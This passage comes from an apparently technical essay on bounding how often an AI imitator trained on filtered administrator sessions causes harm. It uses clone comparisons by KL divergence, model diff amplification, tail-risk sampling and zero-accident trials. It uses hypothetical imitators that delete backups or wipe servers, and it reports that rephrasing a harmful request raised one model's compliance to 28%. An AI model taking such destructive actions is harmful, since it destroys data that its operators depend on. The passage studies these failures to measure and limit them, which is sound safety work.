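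Looking for several kinds of harm at once weakens the limit slightly. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) give log(M/0.05)/m as a limit that holds for all M kinds together, which is about 6/m for 20 kinds. They warn against counting only the kinds that didn't turn up, because the limit then holds less often than it should. Experts can't look for a harm that nobody has thought of, so the company still depends on the 1/p bound for those harms.

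### Comparing two clones

Reading the recordings can't reveal errors that training introduced. To look for those, the builder can train two clones in the same way, one on all 100,000 sessions (the full clone) and one on the 10,000 kept sessions (the filtered clone), and then:

1. Let the filtered clone carry out tasks on test servers.
2. For each session, add up the log-probabilities that the filtered clone gave to its own commands, and subtract those that the full clone gives to the same commands. Leave out the server's responses.
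3. Average the differences and compare the result with log(1/p), which is 2.303 nats for the top tenth.

If both clones were exact, the filter's choices didn't depend on luck, and the filter kept a tenth of every kind of task, the difference would be exactly 2.303 for every session. In practice the differences vary, and their average estimates the KL divergence between the clones.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this simple average is correct in expectation but noisy, and can be negative. They propose calculating the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each step and adding up the results. This estimate is also correct in expectation, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average.

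The builder still needs the simple differences, because the average can hide a rare problem. A difference of 9.2 nats means that the filtered clone is 10,000 times as likely as the full clone to produce that session, which is 1,000 times the ratio the filter allows. But if one session in 1,000 is like this, the average rises by just 0.007 nats. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes the general point that the full distribution of these log ratios is more informative about extremes than their mean. The builder should therefore sort the sessions by difference and read those at the top.

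This test would catch the problem in the earlier upgrade example, where the filter selected for luck. An exact clone of the successful upgrades has an average difference of 3.9 nats. In the half of its sessions where it deletes the backups, the difference is 6.2 nats, or a factor of 500.

Long sessions also produce large differences by chance. If the clones' log-probabilities disagree at random by about 0.05 nats per token, the total difference over 1,000 tokens is typically about 1.6 nats. Comparing two versions of the full clone trained with different random seeds shows how much variation to expect without filtering.

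The test's main weakness is that the full clone only approximates the administrators. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured the errors in such approximations. They treated one language model's output as an artificial language, so that they knew the true probability of every sentence, and trained new models on a million samples from it. The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, especially rare ones, and tended to overestimate that of garbled ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

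The test can miss a serious problem if the full clone also makes odd behavior too likely. Suppose administrators wipe a server once in a billion sessions, the full clone once in 10,000, and the filtered clone once in 1,000. The two clones' log probabilities differ by 2.3 nats, exactly what the filter allows, but the filtered clone wipes servers a million times as often as people do. Cohen and colleagues identified the same gap between people and a model of them in KL penalties. The test also misses errors that the clones share. If both learned to reformat disks from the same web forum, they may do it equally often, and the difference will be close to zero.

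The opposite error is less dangerous. If the full clone assigns too little probability to a rare but genuine way of working, the difference looks too large, and the builder wastes some time reading harmless sessions.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a related technique that helps find rare behavior but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The technique generates text while exaggerating what fine-tuning changed. At each token, it subtracts the model's scores before fine-tuning from its scores after, and adds a multiple of the difference to the later scores. In one experiment, 5% of the training examples contained bad medical advice, and the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification, it did so once in 30. A builder who trains on the full record first and the kept sessions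 second could amplify the difference between the models from those two stages.

### Counting the kept share for each kind of task

The factor of ten applies to every task only if the filter keeps a tenth of each kind. The company can check this by dividing the number of sessions it recorded of each kind by the number it kept. In the earlier example, the filter kept only 100 of the 10,000 hard sessions. Splitting up the rest might give these figures:

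| Kind of task | Recorded | Kept | Real factor | Limit on harm if every kept session is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets | 30,000 | 6,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Other routine work | 60,000 | 3,900 | 15 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Hard tasks | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 33 |

The last column applies the 3/m rule to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety reviewers do the same for patients of different ages. Even if experts read all 100 hard sessions and find nothing wrong, they can't rule out harm in 3% of hard tasks.

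Filtering with a learned scorer often keeps a larger share of some kinds of data than others. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) applied a popular quality filter for web text to 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas. Scores varied by subject, with science among the highest. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes such filters as "implicit domain mixers", because selecting for quality also changes the mix of topics.

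Language model developers already use one remedy, which is to select text by quality within each topic. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers sorted web text into 24 topics, discarded the lowest-quality 40% of each topic, and used the best text at up to seven times its natural rate.

### Testing for harm in use

The company has to run the imitator to see the combined effect of the filter, the training and the servers. The 3/m rule also gives the number of trials needed. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 trials without an accident, and for 1 in 10,000 it needs 30,000. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) calls this kind of test a zero-acceptance experiment and describes it as standard for disease control in animal facilities.

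A test this strict often fails an imitator that meets the target. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one accident in 3,000 trials is 78%. A longer test can allow a few accidents. Observing three or fewer in 7,750 trials also supports a rate below 1 in 1,000, and an imitator as careful as the administrators would pass this longer test 99% of the time.

Measuring a rate takes more trials than showing that it is low. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that estimating a rate of one in a million to within about half its value takes 15 to 19 million trials. The number scales with the rarity of the event, so estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same relative precision takes roughly 16,000 trials.

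The company also has to choose the version before the test. If it tests 20 versions that each destroy data in 1 session in 1,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through 3,000 trials without an accident. Releasing that version because of its clean record would be a mistake.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare harms with fewer trials. The method samples from a copy of the model that has been altered to produce harmful answers more often. It then weights each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered copy. With 500 samples, it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. However, the estimate misses any kind of harm that the altered copy never produces.

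Each of their estimates applies to a single prompt, and rephrasing one harmful request raised the chance that Llama-3.1-8B would comply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A company that tests only its own neatly written tasks could therefore badly underestimate the harm from real users' requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger set. In its forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of those about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is useful for planning, but a tenfold error is as large as the entire increase in risk that the bound allows for the filter.

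A different method can prove that an imitator breaks the bound on a particular task. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how to search the tree of possible outputs for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. The search may miss some harmful outputs, so the total can be too low but never too high. If the total exceeds the rate the filter allows for that task, the imitator breaks the bound, but a low total is no evidence of safety.

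### A budget for the running example

The company can combine the risks to see which matters most. Suppose it ranks all its sessions together, as in the hard-task example, and all ten destructive sessions are among the 100 hard ones it keeps. Suppose also that the imitator diverges from an exact clone by 0.01 nats per session, averaged over the tasks it will receive. Finally, suppose the company has the imitator attempt new tasks, keeps the best tenth of its attempts at each kind of task, and trains a second imitator on those attempts with the same accuracy.

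| Stage | Highest possible rate of destroyed data |
|---|---|
| Administrators | 0.01% |
| Keep the top tenth of every kind of task | 0.1% |
| Keep only 1% of hard tasks instead | 1% |
| Allow for the imitator's errors | 3.1% |
| Filter the imitator's own attempts | 31% |
| Allow for the second imitator's errors | 38% |

Recalculating the total without each problem shows how much it contributes:

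| Change to the plan | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 38% |
| Rank within each kind of task from the start | 19% |
| Make both imitators exact | 10% |
| Skip the second round | 3.1% |
| Skip the second round and rank within each kind of task | 1.4% |
| Make all three changes | 0.1% |

The second round contributes the most to the limit, and skipping it loses only the extra improvement in scores. Ranking within each kind of task is also easy. With both changes, the limit is 1.4%. Nearly all of that comes from the imitator's errors, and the filter alone accounts for 0.1%.

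These are upper limits, and combining them can give absurd results. If the company knew its base rate only from a clean audit of 3,000 sessions, it would have to start from 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and the original plan's limit would exceed 100%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious 95% limits can backfire when used in further calculations, and recommend using all available information about the rate instead. The company's information could include how many past incidents passed the filter and how often the imitator invents commands.

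The allowance for imitator error is hard to reduce by calculation, because nobody can directly measure how far the imitator diverges from people, but trials can reduce it. If one imitator, chosen in advance, completes 3,000 randomly chosen real tasks without destroying data, its rate of destroying data is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, whatever the source of its errors. Only about 300 of those tasks would be hard ones, which supports a limit of 1% for hard tasks. The company would need ten times as many hard tasks to support the same 1 in 1,000 limit for them.
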